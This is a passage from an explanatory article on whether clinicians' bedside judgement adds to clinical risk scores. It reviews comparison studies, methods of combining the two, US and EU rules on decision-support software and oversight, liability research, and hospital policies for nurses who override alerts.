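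Treatment can also hide real skill. Suppose that 16 of the admitted patients and 4 of the others would have done badly without treatment, and that treatment saves 12 of the 16. Each group then has 4 recorded bad outcomes, so the test gives a covariance of zero even though the clinician chose very well.

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover predictions that influence the outcome. They argue that the problem is limited here because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided on the procedure and because they could see when patients who had gone home came back. Both facts reduce the problem, but a specialist can only treat patients who are in the hospital, and some people who bleed at home never return.

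The best protection is to choose an outcome that the clinician's decision can't affect, and to look for it equally hard in every patient. If everyone gets the same tests, bacterial infection at the time of examination is a better outcome to use than a later need for intensive care.

### Clinicians and models on the same patients

In several studies, clinicians and a model have predicted the same outcome. One of the best known is SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill adults at five American hospitals. In 1995, William Knaus and colleagues published its model for predicting survival to 180 days, whose inputs included diagnosis, age, neurological function and physiological measurements. In about 4,000 patients whose data had not been used to build it, the model ranked patients about as well as their physicians did, with an AUC of 0.78. Combining the model's predictions with the physicians' raised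 the AUC to 0.82.

Nguyen, Washington and colleagues (2021), in *Man vs. Machine*, found a similar pattern for unplanned readmissions. They asked 106 clinicians at Parkland Hospital in Dallas to rate, from 1 to 5, the risk that patients due to go home would be readmitted within 30 days. The ratings covered 1,183 stays, and the clinicians made them without seeing the result of a model that used 24 items from the health record. About 21% of the patients were readmitted.

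| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.66 | 43.9% | 79.0% |
| Model | 0.66 | 75.2% | 48.9% |
| Both, combined by regression | 0.70 | 65.5% | 66.7% |

Clinicians and the model ranked patients equally well but often disagreed about individuals (kappa 0.16), so combining them could improve on either alone. Nguyen and colleagues don't report testing the combined equation on separate patients, so its 0.70 may be too high, though probably only slightly, because the equation has few terms and there were 246 readmissions.

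When clinicians gave a social or mental health problem as the most likely reason for a return, they predicted somewhat worse than the model. The researchers had expected them to do well because clinicians know about patients' home lives. Combining the clinicians' predictions with the model's still worked best for these patients, with an AUC of 0.74, so even a less accurate opinion can add information.

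The test can also be reversed to check whether a score improves a clinician's predictions. In *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*, Miller, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) compared staff predictions with the LACE index, a simple score based on length of stay, urgency of admission, other illnesses and emergency visits. In 359 patients, the AUC was 0.69 for senior physicians, 0.64 for residents, 0.63 for nurses and 0.62 for LACE. The index improved the residents' predictions but not the senior physicians'. A hospital with only a weak score may gain little by showing it to experienced staff.

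### With and without the patient

Two studies of sepsis reached opposite conclusions about physicians, and one important difference in design was whether the physicians could see the patient.

In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024) asked emergency physicians at the bedside, 15 minutes after each patient arrived, to rate the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. The study covered 2,484 encounters with critically ill patients and excluded patients with an obvious diagnosis. The physicians' gestalt had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a regression model that selected its own variables and 0.66 or 0.67 for four standard scores.

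van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, gave four physicians in Maastricht a simulated health record for each of 100 past patients with sepsis. The physicians predicted who would die within 31 days and had an AUC of 0.74. A machine-learning model had 0.85.

The Maastricht physicians had no patient to examine, so the study could not have detected any contribution from examination. They could beat the model only by making better use of the same record, and formulas have usually done that better than clinicians since Meehl's day. Van Doorn and colleagues concede that working from records alone may have made the physicians look worse than they are. The comparison is also imprecise, because only 13 of the 100 patients died. The model's reported sensitivity of 92% means it identified 12 of the 13,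 and missing one more would have lowered the sensitivity to 85%. The published confidence interval, 87% to 95%, is therefore much too narrow.

Knack and colleagues' design favoured the physicians. Morgenstern (2024) points out in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis* that after 15 minutes, only 2% of patients had enough data for the full SOFA score, which measures organ failure, and 7% had enough for SIRS, an older set of criteria for inflammation. But the physicians could already see and question the patient.

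The study also defined the outcome as a diagnosis of sepsis in the discharge record, which doctors write. A physician who suspects sepsis in the first 15 minutes orders cultures and antibiotics, and colleagues may keep that diagnosis. Some patients may have developed sepsis days later, which would make a correct early "no" look like a mistake. Morgenstern adds that being asked about sepsis may have made physicians consider it. He nonetheless believes the result, but admits to a long-standing dislike of decision tools. The result is good evidence that experienced physicians can recognise sepsis quickly in very ill patients, but weaker evidence about patients who don't yet look ill.

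Seeing the patient may only partly explain the difference. The emergency physicians judged whether a patient had sepsis, whereas the Maastricht physicians predicted who would die within 31 days. Physicians may be better at recognising what is wrong with a patient now than at predicting death.

None of these studies collected two estimates for the same patient, one from the record alone and one after the examination. That would be a cleaner design, because the difference between the estimates would measure what the examination added.

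### Larger and more recent studies

In a 2025 study, triage nurses' predictions did not improve a model's predictions of hospital admission, which suggests that bedside judgement does not always help. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), researchers trained the model on 1.8 million past visits and tested it on 46,912 new ones at six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The model predicted admission with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the nurses.

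With that many visits, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the model included a language model for clinical text, so it may already have had the nurses' triage notes. The outcome was also a decision by other staff, so if a nurse correctly saw that a patient was very ill but the doctor sent the patient home, the study would have counted the nurse as wrong.

Researchers are also trying to identify patients for whom a model's prediction is likely to be wrong. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) describes a second model that identifies doubtful predictions so that the system can hide them from staff. The researchers built models for emergency triage and discharge with data from two hospitals, then simulated people's decisions with and without the doubtful predictions. The idea fits well with bedside examination, since a missing score might prompt a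 more careful look. But the simulation didn't include examinations, so the study can't show whether real clinicians would do better than the hidden predictions.

### Ways to merge the two predictions

Even when clinicians add information, a bad method of combining it with the risk score can waste it. These are the results of several methods for the 100 patients in the first example.

| Method | Risk if admitted | Risk if sent home | Squared error |
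|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Clinician's decision, read as 100% or 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.380 |
| Simple average of the two | 60% | 10% | 0.185 |
| Best weighted average (82% model, 18% clinician) | 34% | 16% | 0.149 |
| Regression | 32% | 8% | 0.146 |

The simple average is worse than the model alone, even though the clinician's decisions were informative, because it treats "admit" as certainty. Regression uses data from past patients to estimate how much risk an "admit" decision indicates, and it also limits double counting of information that the model and clinician share.

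Nguyen and colleagues fitted one such equation for all patients. Alur and colleagues fitted a separate line in each group, so the clinician's opinion can count for a lot in the middle of the risk range and nothing at the top. However, each line is estimated from fewer patients, so a hospital with 1,000 patients should probably start with the single equation.

A more flexible method is to give the clinician's prediction to a machine-learning model as another input. Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, call this a centaur model, after chess teams that pair a person with a computer. They prove that a centaur's lowest possible squared error is never higher than that of the best weighted average, because the centaur can fit the data in more ways. That flexibility can also lead it to fit noise when there are few patients.

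They tested the idea on 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants at Mayo Clinic Arizona, 23% of which led to a readmission within 30 days. The ordinary model had an AUC of 84.0%, and the centaur had 86.4%. This looks like evidence for clinical intuition, but the way the researchers obtained the human predictions makes that doubtful:

1. In an online survey, 38 clinicians read the recorded data on 83 past patients and gave 125 estimates of risk. They did not see the patients.
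2. The researchers fitted a linear formula that imitated those estimates. It used six recorded facts: age, body mass index, creatinine, average blood glucose, a history of diabetes and HbA1c, a measure of long-term glucose.
3. They applied the formula to all 1,537 patients and gave its output to the model as a new input.

The centaur therefore contains no bedside observations. Its "human" input is a weighted sum of six variables that the model already had, and that sum alone predicted readmission with an AUC of only 57%.

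Dean and colleagues prove that the gain from adding human input to a model depends on the part of that input that a model of the same form can't reproduce from the recorded data. The clinicians' formula is a weighted sum, so a linear model could reproduce it exactly and would gain nothing from it. The study's model was made of decision trees, which need many splits to approximate such a sum, so being given the sum may have helped. The gain could also be partly chance. One way to check would be to replace the clinicians' formula with sums of the same six facts using random weights. If the AUC rose just as much, the gain would not have come from the clinicians' intuition.

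The method is sound and would be worth repeating with estimates from clinicians who had examined each patient. That would take more work than a survey, because someone would also have to make an estimate for every new patient.

### A protocol for one hospital

An emergency department could run the test for suspected infection in adults like this:

1. **Fix the question.** Choose one outcome, such as a bacterial infection present on arrival, and write down the analysis before collecting any data.
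2. **Use the best model available.** It should have access to the whole record. Save the score as it stood at the time of the examination, along with the inputs it had.
3. **Get an estimate from the record.** A clinician who has not met the patient reads the file and writes down a probability from 0 to 100%.
4. **Get an estimate from the bedside.** The treating clinician examines the patient, reads the same file and does the same, before seeing the score. Both clinicians should have the same test results. They should also swap roles regularly, so that the comparison is not between a good forecaster and a bad one.
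5. **Record the reasons.** The treating clinician notes the findings that mattered most, including normal ones.
6. **Find out what happened to everyone.** Each patient gets the same basic tests and a telephone call after 30 days, whether or not they went home. Two reviewers who don't know the estimates or the score decide who had an infection.
7. **Compare patients with similar scores.** Divide them into about five groups by risk. In each group, check whether the bedside estimates separate patients with and without an infection, and whether they do so better than the estimates from the record.
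8. **Check the combination on later patients.** Fit the equation to the first two thirds and test it on the rest. Report the squared error, and also how many treatment decisions would change and how many of those changes would be right.

For step 4, the hospital should save a risk score from the same moment as the clinician's rating. In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* (2025), attending physicians rated the probability of bacterial infection after a short first assessment, before any laboratory or imaging results. This isolates the first impression well, but comparing such a rating with a score that already includes a lactate result the clinician hasn't seen is unfair to the clinician.

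The number of patients needed depends on how much information clinicians add. Suppose that 20% of a group have the outcome, and that the clinicians' estimates split the group into halves with rates of 26% and 14%. The hospital would need about 350 patients in the group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 500 after correcting for testing five groups. All five groups together would need 2,500 patients, which a department that sees 20 suitable patients a day could recruit in about four months. Comparing the bedside estimates with those from the record would take more patients, because the difference between them is likely to be smaller.

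If clinicians add information only in the middle groups, the hospital can concentrate its most careful examinations there. It should still examine the others, because an examination may reveal something unrelated to the predicted outcome, such as a dialysis catheter or a broken hip. The hospital should repeat the test after any large change to the model, because the new version may already include the information that clinicians used to add.

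Even if combining the risk score with the examination gives accurate predictions, a randomised trial is needed to show that it improves decisions. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful design from two Swedish ambulance services. When there were more low-priority patients than ambulances, the researchers randomly assigned patients to the nurse's usual judgement or to judgement aided by a risk score, and looked at who got the first free ambulance. A hospital could run a similar trial of its combined risk estimate when two patients need the last monitored bed.

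## Who may override a score and who is responsible

A clinician with good grounds for overriding a score also needs the authority to do so, and may be held responsible for the result. As of December 2026, American rules cover the software behind a risk score in some detail but contain almost nothing about a nurse who disagrees with the score. Hospitals mostly have to decide for themselves how to handle such disagreements.

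### When the FDA regulates a score

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in guidance that it last revised in January, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
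2. It uses the kind of medical information that clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms and single test results.
3. It supports a health care professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose, identifying its inputs and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. In one of the agency's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition even though it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. It fails partly because users cannot tell which data it uses from the patient's record or which variables mattered most.

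Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency's examples show how much this matters for risk scores.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
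| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Device |
| Detects sepsis from patient information and sends an alert | Device |
| Analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration | Device |

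A HAS-BLED calculator, which a doctor consults before prescribing a blood thinner, would probably be exempt, but a sepsis alert would not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has still not defined "time-critical", so the status of tools between these two is somewhat uncertain.

The guidance is not binding, and a product can be called a device without FDA having reviewed it. In May 2026, Bayesian Health, which grew out of the research on TREWS, announced the first FDA clearance for continuous AI sepsis monitoring, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. By then, hospitals had been using continuously updated sepsis scores for years.

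The FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine. It can examine an alert, but the hospital controls the protocol that turns the alert into an order for fluids.

### Reviewing the basis when a fact is missing

Suppose an alert lists low blood pressure, a raised lactate and an age of 81 as the reasons for it. A nurse can confirm that all three are correct and still not learn that the model has no information about dialysis. This kind of explanation covers only what went into the calculation, so it is least helpful when the important fact was left out.

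FDA's recommendations partly address this. The agency wants software to flag missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. That would help if a model uses creatinine and the result is missing, but the software would not flag missing dialysis status if the model has no field for it. FDA also wants the software's recommendations to be based on inputs that "do not omit material information". Whether dialysis is material depends on the recommendation. A developer could reasonably leave it out when estimating sepsis risk, but not when advising a large volume of fluid.

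Both recommendations are for software that seeks the exemption, which a sepsis alert can't get. A developer could still follow them, and once someone has done the input audit, a hospital could add its own line to the alert, such as "This score does not use dialysis status."

In Jabbour and colleagues' study, explanations also failed to protect clinicians from a biased model. The FDA warns that automation bias, which includes failing to act because no alert appeared, gets worse when people have to act quickly. When no alert appears, there is no recommendation to review, so a nurse who sees a grey patient with a low score has to judge from the patient alone.

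### The end of the federal model card

Since January 2025, a separate American rule has required developers of federally certified health record software to give users 31 "source attributes", or facts about the model, for any predictive tool the software supplies. This list is often called a model card. Hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

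The attributes include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data it was trained on and how well it performed in testing. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) states that developers must disclose whether a tool uses certain kinds of data, such as demographic details and social circumstances. Developers don't have to list every variable, so a hospital auditing the 66 features of Epic's sepsis model would still have to ask Epic for the list.

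On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that removes the model card requirement and a related duty to manage the tool's risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the rule's effective date as 28 December. ONC had first proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the model card.

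Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for removing the cards. ONC found that clinicians rarely opened them during care and that compliance discouraged investment, and it regards the safety of algorithms as a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards were really for the staff who choose and oversee a hospital's software.

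That objection seems right, because a committee deciding whether to buy the software has time to read a model card. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a small independent hospital will have less bargaining power than a large chain.

The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a decision tool uses race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It does not, however, require anyone to disclose that a tool does not account for dialysis.

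### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system. The design must also enable them to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

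The word "authority" matters most for nurses. If a hospital makes nurses responsible for checking an alert but lets a charge nurse overrule them by citing the same alert, it would struggle to show that it had given them authority. However, the Act does not specify which staff member must have the final say or protect a clinician whose override turns out badly.

None of this binds hospitals yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, so it should apply to most hospital risk scores.

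### Liability for following and for overriding

In an American negligence case, the patient generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury, so a mistaken decision that harms nobody rarely leads to a claim. The risk of a lawsuit therefore depends on whether the score pointed to the right treatment for the individual patient.

| | Clinician follows the score | Clinician overrides it |
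|---|---|---|
| Score points to the right treatment | Claim unlikely | Possible claim against the clinician and hospital, with the alert as evidence |
| Score points to the wrong treatment | Possible claim against the clinician, hospital or developer | Claim unlikely |

Following a protocol is not a complete defence. If a reasonable nurse would have noticed the dialysis catheter and questioned the fluids, a nurse who gave them without looking could be negligent. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and could also be at fault for choosing a poor model or writing a protocol without exceptions.

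In a 2019 JAMA article, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that current law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, because departing from standard care exposes them to liability. A sepsis protocol complicates this because the hospital may present the protocol itself as standard care.

Developers are harder to sue in the United States. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and contracts can shift the cost of claims to the hospital. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

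*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that American provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument works well for a defect in the model but less well for a fact that only the nurse could see.

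### Experiments with mock jurors

Two experiments suggest how jurors might react. In the first, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to read one of four versions of a case in which a doctor's choice of drug dose harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then judged whether the decision was reasonable.

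Doctors fared better if they had given standard care, and also if they had followed the AI's advice. Accepting a recommendation for standard care therefore protected them, but rejecting a recommendation for unusual care and giving standard care instead did not offer similar protection.

A clinician who refuses to give protocol fluids is in a discouraging legal position. If jurors see the fluids as standard care, the clinician has departed from both the standard and the computer's advice, and neither offers protection.

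The other experiment concerned missed diagnoses. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave about 1,300 American adults a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows the share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care.

| What the AI found | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
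|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI detected it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants were more likely to blame a radiologist who overrode a correct AI than one who used no AI, by 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist reduced blame little or not at all. In the brain-bleed case, participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. A hospital that records its alerts' positive predictive value may therefore help protect its staff from blame, as well as help its auditors.

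Neither experiment reproduced a trial, because participants read short summaries, did not deliberate as a jury and heard no opposing experts. More importantly, the doctors had no bedside finding that the AI lacked. Jurors might judge an override much more kindly if the clinician could point to a catheter documented in the record, but nobody seems to have tested this.

No court appears to have decided whether a clinician was negligent for following or overriding a machine-learning risk score. In a 2024 review in the New England Journal of Medicine, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha found few American decisions about injuries involving software, and most of those involved conventional software. Some disputes may have ended in confidential settlements.

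### Who may stop a protocol

Because there is so little law on the subject, a hospital's own policy matters a great deal. These policies tend to be clearer about responding to alerts than about disagreeing with them. For example, Scientific American reports that bedside staff at the Kaiser Permanente hospital where Elven Mitchell works must evaluate every alert from the central monitoring team.

A sensible policy would let any nurse pause an order that a score has triggered, but leave it to a physician or another authorised prescriber to cancel it. Pausing is easy to reverse. It can still do harm if the patient really does need fluids at once, so the pause needs a short time limit. A dispute might go like this:

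1. The nurse pauses only the disputed order, continues the rest of the protocol and tells the charge nurse what the finding is.
2. The charge nurse calls the treating physician and does not restart the order by citing the alert, because the alert is what the nurse is questioning.
3. The physician examines the patient or speaks to the nurse within ten minutes, then confirms, changes or cancels the order.
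4. If the physician does not respond, or the nurse still thinks the order is dangerous, either nurse calls a senior physician or the rapid response team.

The ten minutes is a suggestion. A patient in shock, for example, may need a decision within two minutes. In Henderson, a physician intervened only because the argument was loud enough to overhear.

Quality targets can make staff reluctant to deviate. Under Medicare's sepsis measure, SEP-1, certain patients should receive 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. A smaller volume is acceptable if a prescriber documents the amount and a reason, such as heart failure or kidney failure. A nurse's note alone isn't enough, which is another reason to involve a physician quickly.

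### What an override note should record

The note should let a colleague understand the decision the same night and a researcher assess it a year later. This example is for a fictional patient with heart failure.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score and time | Sepsis score 42, calculated at 21:10 |
| Order not followed | 2 litres of intravenous fluid |
| Parts of the protocol continued | Blood cultures, lactate, antibiotics |
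| Finding | Severe heart failure; crackles in both lungs at 21:20 |
| Was it an input? | Diagnosis yes, crackles no |
| Reason | Changes the harm from fluids, not the chance of sepsis |
| Who decided | Nurse paused the order; physician changed it to 250 ml at 21:27 |
| Next check | 21:45, or sooner if blood pressure falls |
| What happened | Reviewer completes after discharge |

The reason field separates disagreements about probability from disagreements about harm. Without it, an analyst might count this override as a mistake if the patient turned out to have sepsis, even though nobody had denied that the patient had it.

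Software can fill in several of these fields. The technical work is modest because the 2023 certification rule already required record systems to export feedback on simpler decision prompts, including the action taken, the user, the date and the location. A nurse who must fill in nine fields may give the fluids instead, so the form should require only the finding and the reason before the pause takes effect. If there is no time to type, the nurse can say them aloud to a colleague.

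Clinicians may worry that a note explaining an override will be used against them, and it could be. But even without the note, the health record will show the alert and that no treatment followed. A note written at the time at least shows that the clinician had examined the patient and had a reason.

### What nurses' organisations want

National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, has asked for a say in how hospitals use AI and for protection from discipline when nurses disregard automated advice, according to the Associated Press report on the Henderson case. That protection would be close to the right to pause an order. It would need limits, because a hospital must be able to discipline a nurse who ignores alerts without looking at the patient. Protection for overrides that follow an examination and a prompt call to a physician would be easier to defend.

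Other complaints are about how hospitals introduce the tools. Melissa Beebe's union contract entitled nurses at UC Davis to discuss BioButton with management beforehand, but she told Scientific American that leaders had few clear answers about how quickly staff had to respond to its alerts. Nancy Hagans, president of the New York State Nurses Association, said that hospitals sometimes bypass the safeguards that used to govern new medical technology. Her union also argues that hospitals are spending money on AI while wards are short of staff. The unions therefore have an interest in jobs as well as safety, though nurses on short-staffed wards also have less time to check an alert.

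Wells and Park (2026) argue in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools "with no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error." Their report comes from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and draws on focus groups with nurses. It opens with a fictional nurse who can't find anyone with the power to override the scheduling software. For the claim about missing guidance, they cite a press release about a National Nurses United survey and a Scientific American article, neither of which can show how common the problem is. Still, it is fair to ask who is responsible, and a hospital could answer that in a one-page policy.

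Hospitals say that clinicians remain in charge. Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that its monitoring tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the systems. Such statements don't cover what happens when members of the care team disagree with one another.

Some hospitals have given nurses more influence over the design of algorithmic tools. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a model to predict bedsores and now trains colleagues to use it. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said he at first hired doctors but no nurses for his team, until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first and believing the nurse if a doctor disagrees. That is a good way to find out how an alert works in practice, but it would be too simple as a rule for settling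 overrides.

### Oversight after the software goes live

Clinicians seem to become less involved once a model is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinician oversight after launch. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist that runs from initial design to maintenance.

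The review cannot establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live. A study may not mention a committee that meets every month. The review also covers only twelve studies. Even if they were a random sample of deployments, finding none with a formal mechanism would be compatible with about one in five having one. Hospitals may also monitor a model's accuracy through data staff, without asking the clinicians who receive its alerts.

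A data team can see that a score's AUC has fallen, but it can't see that nurses keep stopping the same order for the same reason unless someone records each override and the reason for it. If 15 override notes in a month mention dialysis, the hospital should change the fluid order, regardless of the AUC.

A Medicare pilot shows how informative it can be to record both the AI's decision and the clinician's. In six states, AI helps decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Insurance approval is a very different task from spotting sepsis, and these figures don't show that every reversal was right. The public learned of the reversals only because the programme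 had recorded both decisions and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had sued for the records.
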